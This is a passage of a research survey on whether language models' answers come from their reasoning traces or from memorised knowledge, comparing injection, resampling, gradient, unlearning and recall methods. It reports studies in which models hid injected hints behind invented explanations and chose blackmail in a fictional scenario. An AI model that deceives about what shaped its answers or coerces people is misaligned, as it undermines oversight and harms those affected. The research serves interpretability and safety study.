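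Draft reliance is better understood as a test of whether the explanation in the reply changes the answer than as a measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. Xiong and colleagues interpret two matching answers as a sign that the trace alone determines the answer, but a model that ignored the trace completely could also give the same answer twice. QwQ-32B had the highest average reliance on GPQA, 83.83%, and the lowest average consistency, 19.54%. In the table, its two answers matched on 87.37% of questions, and both followed the altered conclusion on at most 11.69%. So on roughly three quarters of the questions, it gave the same answer both times and contradicted the last sentence of the trace.

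Low consistency, like resistance to a misleading cue, has two possible explanations. The model may be ignoring the trace, or it may be following the trace's earlier argument instead of the new ending. The versions with a plausible argument reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. They raised R1-Qwen-32B's consistency from 17.41% to 42.81% but lowered R1-Llama-8B's from 41.45% to 27.17%.

Wang and colleagues interpret such resistance as confidence in the reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues call the answer unfaithful to the trace. Neither experiment can show which description is right, because both leave the earlier argument in place.

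The measures are still useful for comparing the same model at different points in training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) use both to follow models through reinforcement learning and conclude that a trace can become easier to monitor without having a stronger effect on the answer.

### Injecting reasoning and asking the model about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put new content into the trace and let the model continue from there, a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that nearly always appears in the answer (here, Einstein). They inserted a hint to leave that item out, using either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a more plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups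 had co-opted Einstein's name.

Each model answered every request 100 times under each condition. Afterward, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing, and a judge model checked whether the reply gave the injected reason as the answering model's own.

| Model | Item present, no hint | Item present, extreme hint | Item present, plausible hint | Admits extreme hint | Admits plausible hint |
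|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints lowered the item's rate by 56 to 93 percentage points. The request and the weights stayed the same, so the inserted text must have caused the change. At least for these requests, then, the trace is not only a commentary on an answer the model has already fixed.

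The injection experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning because "NO Einstein" is an order, which the model can follow without inference, as it can a misleading cue. A list of great scientists also has no correct answer, so stored knowledge is less likely to override the injected text than it would be if that text made a false claim about the Krebs cycle. When an injection succeeds, the answer follows the altered trace, so the two usually agree rather than contradict each other.

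The follow-up question tests a much easier method of attribution, which is to ask the model. The experimenters already know the cause, so they can score the model's explanation. After extreme hints, the models gave the real reason in about 8% of cases on average. More often they invented one, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and report that internal directions associated with deception and sycophancy were active during the invented explanations. That activity is a correlation, and a model could also produce a conventional justification because people usually give one when asked such a question.

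The admission rates for plausible hints probably understate how often models that followed a hint admitted it. Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question in all 30,000 injected runs, including those where the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item in only 56.4% of the plausible-hint runs. If all its admissions came from those runs, it admitted the influence in about 63% of them, rather than the reported 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the main finding stands.

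### Resampling parts of the trace

Sentences that experimenters insert into a trace may have effects that the model's own sentences wouldn't. Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps in the middle of traces, and the wording affected the results. One step listed the answer options again with their labels shifted by one place. They counted a response from QwQ-32B as faithful if the model either rejected the step and kept its conclusion or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, 40.35% of responses were faithful when the step looked like a routine rereading, compared with 68.84% when it began with "Wait" and was worded as a reliable external correction.

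Resampling avoids handwritten text by having the model produce the alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, kept the trace up to a given sentence and had R1-Qwen-14B write the rest 100 times, both with that sentence in place and without it. They then compared the final answers, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(answer | Tᵢ replaces Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ)]

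Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ is its replacement. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two answer distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

They applied this to 20 traces from ten difficult mathematics problems. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its five digits, at four binary digits each, suggest 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model's trace starts toward 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and that chance rises sharply.

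An older method, forced answering, would have missed this. It stops the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. At sentence 13 the model has chosen a plan but calculated nothing, so an immediate answer can't benefit from the plan. Across the 20 traces, forced answering rated calculation steps most important, while resampling gave more importance to planning and to sentences where the model doubted or revised its work. Forced answering measures what the model can already use, and resampling measures what a sentence leads it to write later.

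Resampling takes a lot of computation, because scoring an average trace of about 144 sentences requires more than 14,000 continuations. Its results also agree only loosely with those of another method in the same paper, which blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because blocking attention isolates direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. Even so, researchers using different methods would often identify different sentences as important.

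A deleted sentence can also return. If the model drops "let me convert this to decimal" and writes the same thing three sentences later, the answer won't change, and the sentence will look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(answer | no later sentence resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ)]

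One test of resampling used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes choose to blackmail someone. Removing statements about the model's own survival from the traces hardly changed the decision, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. These statements disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects on the decision.

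In the same kind of scenario, they compared handwritten insertions with resampled sentences, which the model had produced itself and which expressed doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas. The handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, whereas some resampled ones eliminated the blackmail. Yet both kinds often changed the plan in the nearby text, in 64.7% and 67.4% of blackmail cases. After a handwritten edit, the model apparently tended to return to its original plan.

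This is a reason to suspect that inserted cues understate the trace's influence, but they don't always do so. Hao and colleagues also wrote their hints by hand, and those hints had very large effects. A direct order to omit one name is easier to follow than a passing expression of doubt, which may explain the difference.

Macar and colleagues also moved traces from one prompt to another. They gave R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had influenced many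 small choices in the trace, and those choices still made the hinted answer more likely after the hint was removed.

A similar transplant could help identify the source of a planted answer. If the original model gave the planted answer after receiving a trace written by the fine-tuned model, the answer must have come from the trace, because the original weights don't contain the planted association. Resampling within one model can't separate the sources this way, because the same weights produce every continuation. It also reveals little about a contradiction that arises after the trace ends, except that the trace's conclusion didn't determine the answer.

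### Scoring segments with gradients

Gradients show how much a small change in each input would change the output, so they make it possible to score a whole trace without rewriting it. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use integrated gradients. This method starts from an uninformative input, usually the vector for a padding token, and moves in small steps toward the real one, adding up the gradients on the way. For dimension i of a token's vector x, with baseline x′ and output F, the score is:

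IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Adding the dimensions gives one score per token. A positive score means that the token made the correct answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made it less likely. Wang, Liu and Ren divide the trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and combine the scores of a segment's N tokens in two ways:

strength = Σ|IG| / √N

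consistency = |ΣIG| / Σ|IG|

A segment of four tokens with scores of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 has a strength of 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 and a consistency of 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. In this method, strong segments with moderate consistency count as important, because mixed positive and negative scores often mark a passage where the model explores and corrects itself.

In traces from R1-Qwen-7B, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength, whether the answer was right or wrong. The low-scoring segments contained more repetition, and a judge model classified 49% of them as breaking off without a logical continuation, compared with 26% of the important ones.

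Wang, Liu and Ren prefer gradients to removing one segment at a time because later text often preserves what an early segment contributed. If one segment derives x = 10 and the next repeats it, removing the first changes little, but gradients can still give it credit. However, the gradient calculation keeps the wording of every later segment fixed, so unlike resampling, it can't show that the model would have written something else after a different start.

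The strengths are also shares of a total within one trace, so even if the answer hardly depended on the trace, some segments would still account for 80% of whatever influence remained. The method is therefore suited to finding the important parts of a trace, but it can't determine whether the trace as a whole mattered more than memory. To explain a contradiction, F would also have to be the probability of the answer the model gave, since a score based on the correct answer doesn't show why the model chose a wrong one.

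### Comparing tokens with the training text

Attributing an answer to memory should ideally involve tracing it to the model's training text. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with OLMo 2, a language model whose training text is open and searchable. Its method, STIM, checks whether the tokens to which the model assigns high probability are also the ones that appeared often in similar contexts in that text.

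For the local score, they find the longest run of preceding words, w, that occurs in the training text together with the token. They take the model's 20 most probable candidates for that position and compare each one's probability with how often it follows w:

local score = ρ(P(candidate | context), frequency of w followed by candidate)

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that the model ranks the candidates in much the same order as their frequencies. Two similar scores use words from the question and from the model's earlier output. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier output and 0.03 for the question. The familiar phrase "appearing 5" may have influenced it more than the list did.

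On grade-school mathematics problems, local context had the highest of the three scores for 67.3% of wrong tokens. The share fell to 47.4% when Li and colleagues made the problems less familiar by using larger numbers, decimals or binary. Across all four of their tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a randomly chosen token.

Correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones in familiar versions of the tasks and lower in unfamiliar versions, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate an error. Answering from memory can also be more accurate than writing out the steps. OLMo 2 capitalized well-known book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly, but only 26.7% of the time when it wrote out its working.

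The larger problem is that STIM involves no intervention, so its scores aren't counterfactual. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" is both the most frequent continuation and the result of the calculation, so a model that calculated the answer would also get a high score. STIM also detects habits of phrasing, which are different from a stored link between a question and its answer. Because it requires searchable training text, researchers can't apply it to most of the reasoning models studied in the literature on contradictions.

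The true counterfactual would be to train the model again without certain documents, which is far too expensive for large models. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a document d, they approximate how an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer, would change if training had given d slightly more weight:

influence(d) ≈ −∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

L is the training loss on the document, θ is the weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. With billions of weights, H is too large to compute exactly, so the estimates are rough. Duplicates are also a problem, because if a thousand documents place the Krebs cycle in the mitochondrial matrix, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them together.

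### Unlearning the content of a step

Researchers can also edit a trained model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that deleting a step from the text is a poor test of whether the step describes what the model does internally, because the model can recover the missing information from its weights. They therefore remove the information from the weights.

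The model first writes out its reasoning. For each sentence in turn, they train a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, changing only part of the feed-forward blocks. Then they ask both models the question again without any written reasoning. Their hard measure counts the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one step rᵢ changes the answer. Their soft measure gives the fall in the original answer's probability:

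hard = 1 if y ≠ y⁽ⁱ⁾* for some step rᵢ, otherwise 0

soft(rᵢ) = p(y | M) − p(y | M⁽ⁱ⁾*)

Another method makes a copy of the model unlearn one reasoning step, then checks whether the copy's answer changes. In tests on four ordinary language models, the answer often changed. The copies' new reasoning also supported different answers, which suggests that unlearning affected more than the final choice of answer letter. The steps with the most effect were not generally the ones that people found plausible as explanations.

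These results depend on the unlearning being precise. In Llama 3 8B, unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted step by 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset. The model kept about 96% to 98% of its answers to other questions from the same dataset, and its average MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

Small side effects can still add up in the hard measure, since one changed answer is enough. Suppose a response has five steps, each unlearned in a separate round, and each round changes 3% of answers for unrelated reasons. If the rounds are independent, these side effects would change at least one answer on about 14% of questions (1 − 0.97⁵).

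When the answer doesn't change, Tutek and colleagues see three possibilities: the unlearning failed to remove the information, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the written reasoning was unfaithful. They therefore regard their rate as a lower limit.

The choice of questions also limits the test's use for studying contradictions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. This excludes questions where the reasoning changed the answer, which are the clearest cases of its influence. A contradiction could remain in the sample if the model answers C both without a trace and after a trace that concludes B. But unlearning the steps that argue for B is an indirect way to find out where C came from. A more direct test would keep the trace, unlearn the association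 between the question and C, and check whether the model then answers B.

### When two methods disagree

Methods can give opposite verdicts on the same answer without either one malfunctioning. Suppose a question has four options, a model's trace concludes A, and its weights also associate the question with A. Suppose the trace and the stored association each add 3 to the logit of A, and every other contribution is zero. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

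| Trace | Stored association | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 99% |
| Removed | Present | 87% |
| Present | Removed | 87% |
| Removed | Removed | 25% |

A model may still answer A both when researchers delete its reasoning trace and when they instead unlearn the memorized association. Each result shows that the removed source wasn't necessary, but not that the other source produced the original answer alone. Assuming that it did would lead researchers to attribute the same answer to memory after the first test and to the trace after the second.

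Measuring probabilities helps a little, because removing either source lowers the probability of A by about 12 percentage points. But this understates the effect of both sources, because once one is gone, removing the other lowers the probability by a further 62 points. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two figures and gives each source 37 points. This divides the credit fairly, but removing either source would not lower the probability by that amount. Researchers have to remove each source separately and then both together to discover that both support the answer.

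Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle answers with several sufficient causes. This problem is likely to be common when the trace and the answer agree, especially on easy questions that a model can answer with or without the trace. Contradictions should be somewhat easier to attribute, because a trace that concludes B provides less support for a final answer of C. It may still provide some, since a trace can argue for C at length before concluding B, and a hint in the prompt could also favor C.

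The table compares these methods with cues, planted answers and head patching.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Adds an assertion to the trace | How often the answer becomes the cued one | The model may be deferring to authority |
| Planted answer | Fine-tunes the weights on a wrong answer | How often the answer becomes the planted one | Planted memories may be unusually strong, and a new trace may carry them |
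| Head patching | Replaces the activations of selected heads | Whether the answer switches | Several differences between the runs could explain the switch |
| Altered conclusion | Rewrites the end of the trace | Draft reliance and draft-answer consistency | The earlier argument still supports the original answer |
| Thought Injection | Inserts a hint into the trace | Whether an expected item disappears, and whether the model admits why | The hint is an order more than an argument |
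| Resampling | Replaces a sentence and everything after it | Change in the distribution of answers | High cost, and no test of memory |
| Transplanted trace | Moves part of a trace to a prompt without the hint | How often the hinted answer remains | Covers only the influence that the text carries |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the input from a neutral baseline | Each segment's share of the influence | Can't compare the whole trace with memory |
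| Token memorization scores | Nothing | Correlation between token probability and frequency in training text | Correct reasoning can produce the same correlation |
| Influence functions | The weight of a training document, by estimate | Estimated change in the answer's score | Rough estimates, and duplicates hide one another's effect |
| Unlearning a step | Removes the step's content from the weights | Whether the answer without a trace changes | Another route may preserve the answer, and side effects may change it |

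## Memory that works through the reasoning trace

Most of these methods treat the trace and memory as separate sources of an answer, but a model can also use its trace to help it recall facts. The clearest evidence is that traces help a good deal even on factual questions with no intermediate steps, such as "Who is the author of this book?"

### Recalling more facts with a trace

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model's stored knowledge is the same in both modes because its weights don't change. Without access to search, the models answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is [X] married to?"

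The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a 2% chance on each attempt appears at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Pass@k at large k therefore measures whether a model can reach an answer at all, even one it rarely gives on the first try.

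Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and those labeled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than the others. That group was small, though, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

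### Tokens without content

One possible reason is that a trace gives the model more computation. Each extra token passes through all the layers, and later tokens can draw on the results, regardless of what the words mean. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original trace. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

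In reasoning mode, the model did better when "Let me think." was repeated than when it appeared once, so the extra length itself helped, apart from any advantage from training that favored that mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. Its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with the single sentence.

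For a single attempt, filler may provide most of the benefit of an ordinary trace. In a separate analysis that excluded a few questions, ordinary traces gave accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9%, not far above the filler results. But across many attempts, no amount of filler fully matched ordinary traces.

Deleting a reasoning trace removes computation as well as content, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model was relying on the content. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length would be a better control.

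### Facts that help the model recall other facts

The content of the trace also helps. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that traces on these questions rarely contained derivations but often listed related facts. They suspected that writing these facts down made it easier for the model to retrieve the answer, an effect they call factual priming.

To test this, they had a model extract the facts from each trace, then remove any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in place of the trace or as extra context with reasoning off. Both versions did considerably better than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the facts worked as well as keeping the full trace.

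Without reasoning, the model said the 10th king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered Birendra with reasoning off when given the list without the entry that identified him as the 10th king. When given filler instead of the list, it named the 7th king.

The filter allowed facts that mentioned the answer as long as they didn't link it to the question, so some lists may have contained a strong hint. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer weakened the effect, but the lists still clearly outperformed filler.

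### When the recalled facts are false

The text a model writes to help itself recall facts can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact.

| Question set | Correct answers, all facts correct | Correct answers, at least one false fact |
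|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this difference is probably due to difficulty, since hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts within each question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They interpret these slopes, both below 1, as a harmful effect of false facts.

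The slopes are weaker evidence that false facts do harm than they appear to be. Some success rates came from as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when false facts do no harm. The researchers also did not insert false facts to see whether the answers changed. Harm is still plausible because correct facts help, but its size is uncertain.

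If a false fact does lead to a wrong answer, the trace and the answer will usually agree, because the error passes from memory into the trace and then into the answer. This may have happened in the Krebs cycle example from Wang and colleagues.

### Facts that a model stores but can't reach directly

A trace can only help a model remember something if the weights contain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from access, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They sampled eight responses to each question and applied two criteria:

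- A model encodes a fact if, without reasoning, it is right more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact.
- A model knows a fact if it is right more than half the time on all four ordinary questions about it. Two of these ask in the direction of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two ask in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

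The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11% or 12% with it.

Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro encoded, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for those from popular pages. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

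In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but didn't know directly, compared with at most 20% of those it didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly gives access to stored facts. The strict definition of knowing may exaggerate the contrast. A model that answers three of the four questions reliably and the fourth only half the time doesn't "know" the fact, so a small improvement counts as a recovery. Facts that fail the encoding test probably need a larger improvement to count as recovered.

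Training can also improve this kind of access. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They gave a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained it, with a small penalty for the wrong format. On new TriviaQA questions, the model answered 45.2% correctly with an empty trace, 60.1% with its usual reasoning and 70.0% after training. The scoring allowed for differences in phrasing.

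The model's accuracy on a set of real search queries also rose, from 30.7% to 34.9%, which suggests that it had not just learned more trivia. Training a copy on the original model's own successful traces helped less, and that copy reached 63.8% on TriviaQA.

It is less clear that the reasoning itself improved. Average trace length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many newly correct responses the model stated the right answer earlier instead of working toward it through related facts. Ma and Hewitt think better guessing is hard to distinguish from better reasoning here. On such questions, a trace may help the model recall the answer even if it doesn't read like an argument.

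### Counting remembered answers

If models used memory to bypass reasoning, they should sometimes give a remembered answer that no longer fits the text. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) tested this with 100 documents on well-known subjects and 12 questions about each. Ten versions of every document kept its structure but used invented people, places, dates and numbers. In one version, the invented place Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and a council was formed in 1949, and the model has to work out how many years passed between the two events. A model that reads the document should answer 11, whatever the real interval was.

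The table covers questions whose answers changed with the document. The reasoning questions involve arithmetic, dates or other inferences. The shortcut rate is meant to measure how often a wrong answer about an invented document matches the answer for the real document.

| Model | Change in accuracy, all reasoning questions (points) | Change in accuracy, inference only (points) | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
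| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −7.4 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −15.7 | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −11.3 | 2.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5 | −8.1 | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | −11.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −10.0 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5 | −10.4 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 | −12.6 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −9.6 | 2.0% |

Every model did worse on the invented documents, but the wrong answers were rarely the original ones. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity with a document helps models reason about it, and that copying directly from memory is not the main cause of their errors.

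The shortcut rates probably understate copying. In a follow-up test, the paper averages the rate over questions and counts any question without errors as zero. It appears to do the same for the main results. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 41 errors on questions that only required finding a stated fact, and no whole number of matches out of 41 gives its published rate of 1.0%. If its 2.0% on reasoning questions is the same kind of average, old answers could make up from about 2% to 19% of its 325 errors. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models, so the main conclusion holds, but copying may be more common than the table suggests.

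Invented names might also fail to trigger any memory, so the follow-up test kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates. The four models tested had shortcut rates of 1.95% to 3.22%, each slightly higher than the same model's rate when everything was replaced. This small increase is consistent with familiar names triggering some recall.

More reasoning didn't remove the advantage of familiar documents. Across all questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 3.10 points higher on real documents at low reasoning effort and 4.36 points higher at high effort, though the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. The cause is unclear. Memory may help a model organize a familiar document, or confirm an answer it has read there. Strange names may also be harder to keep track of, although Qwen3.5-35B lost accuracy on some questions when only the numbers and dates changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think's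 accuracy didn't drop more on documents with more common names.

### Whether a supplied document is a fair test

MemoReason tests a different conflict from the one Wang and colleagues created. It gives the model a document containing the evidence and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Wang and colleagues' exam questions come with neither, so both the remembered answer and the facts the model reasons from have to come from its weights. A model could follow documents faithfully and still depart from its own trace when a question has a familiar answer.

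Models may also have no memorized answer to copy for many MemoReason questions. A model might remember two dates from Wikipedia without ever having seen the number of years between them. Questions that only require finding a stated fact don't have this problem, and their shortcut rates were even lower, from 0.0% to 1.0%. But those answers are also the easiest to read from the document, so memory is unlikely to interfere.

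The benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't show whether a model worked out the new answer in its trace and then gave the old one. The prompts in the main runs also called for a one-line answer, and the GPT-OSS models ran at low reasoning effort.

The results count against a strong version of the competition hypothesis, in which models routinely skip the reasoning and return a remembered answer even when the evidence is in their context. The recall experiments count against another version, in which the trace and memory are separate pathways and relying more on one means relying less on the other. When the list of kings helps a model retrieve Birendra, the answer depends on both the trace and memory.

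The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a strongly stored answer can sometimes override the conclusion of a finished trace. The best evidence remains the combined run by Wang and colleagues, in which models gave planted answers that their traces didn't support. Neither MemoReason nor the recall experiments contradict that result, but they give no reason to think it is common.

### Familiar puzzles with changed conditions

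Altered puzzles are a closer test, because the question is familiar but the remembered solution is wrong. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the answers to 97 well-known puzzles obvious with small edits. One original puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and they can never all become the same color. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

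Models that did well on the originals, including reasoning models, often failed the easier versions. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also put the easier version's logic in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these, so at least some of the failures happened because the models remembered the original, not because they couldn't solve the easy problem.

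*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured memorization more directly. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked how closely it could reproduce the rest. Better recall of a riddle predicted higher accuracy on the original (odds ratio 1.43) and lower accuracy on the altered version (0.76).

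This is good evidence that memory of a puzzle can produce a wrong answer, but the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so they produced no separate trace that memory could override.

Reasoning seems to reduce these errors without eliminating them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate trace. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Some variants are also odd enough to cause errors even if a model doesn't recall the original puzzle. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald.

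A reasoning model's memory of a familiar problem can override the problem as stated, and this can happen within the trace. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the original pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and applied the familiar growth pattern. Malek and colleagues likewise found models reusing steps from the harder original puzzles.

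In cases like these, memory overrides the conditions of the question, but the answer still follows from the trace, so the two don't contradict each other.

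## Answers settled before the trace is finished

A model can also have an answer before its trace reaches one without recalling it from memory. In early commitment, the model works out the answer from the question or in the first few sentences of the trace, and then keeps writing. If the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer, the trace and the answer can disagree.

Suppose a model settles on C a third of the way through a physics problem. It keeps checking its work, drops a minus sign and concludes B. When it writes the final answer, its attention heads can still draw on the question and the early sentences of the trace. If these outweigh the mistaken ending, the model answers C, contradicting its conclusion without relying on a memorized answer.

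When a model settles on an answer early, its trace can contradict that answer only if the later text drifts away from it and then has too little influence to change it. Both are possible, but the combination should be uncommon. Whatever makes the model favor the early answer also influences each new sentence, and models often give the answer that the trace states last. Early commitment should therefore usually produce a trace whose reasoning leads to the answer the model already favored.

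Models also seem to rarely change approach in their visible reasoning. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million of their traces. Only about 6.31% changed approach partway through, and those traces tended to be less accurate. The labeling was conservative, and a new approach can still lead to the same answer, so this is only indirect evidence of how often the conclusion changes within a trace.

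### Reading an answer the model hasn't written yet

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Theirs combined the activations from all the tokens so far, because probes that used a single token did little better than chance.
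- Forced answering makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished trace and names the answer it has settled on, or reports that there isn't one yet.

If the first two methods succeed well before the monitor does, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call the text between those two points performative. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's confidence.

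The probe's prediction can change even when its confidence is high. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an option that would have been right in Python 2. When the difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace, both the text and the probe switched to another option.

Expressions of doubt were also less common in traces where the probe was confident throughout. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU's exam questions, steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Doubt in the text therefore reflects real uncertainty to some extent, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when doubt appeared in a trace and when the probe's reading changed.

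### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues summarized how performative the traces were with a score that compares how quickly the probe and the monitor became more accurate as the trace grew. A score near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
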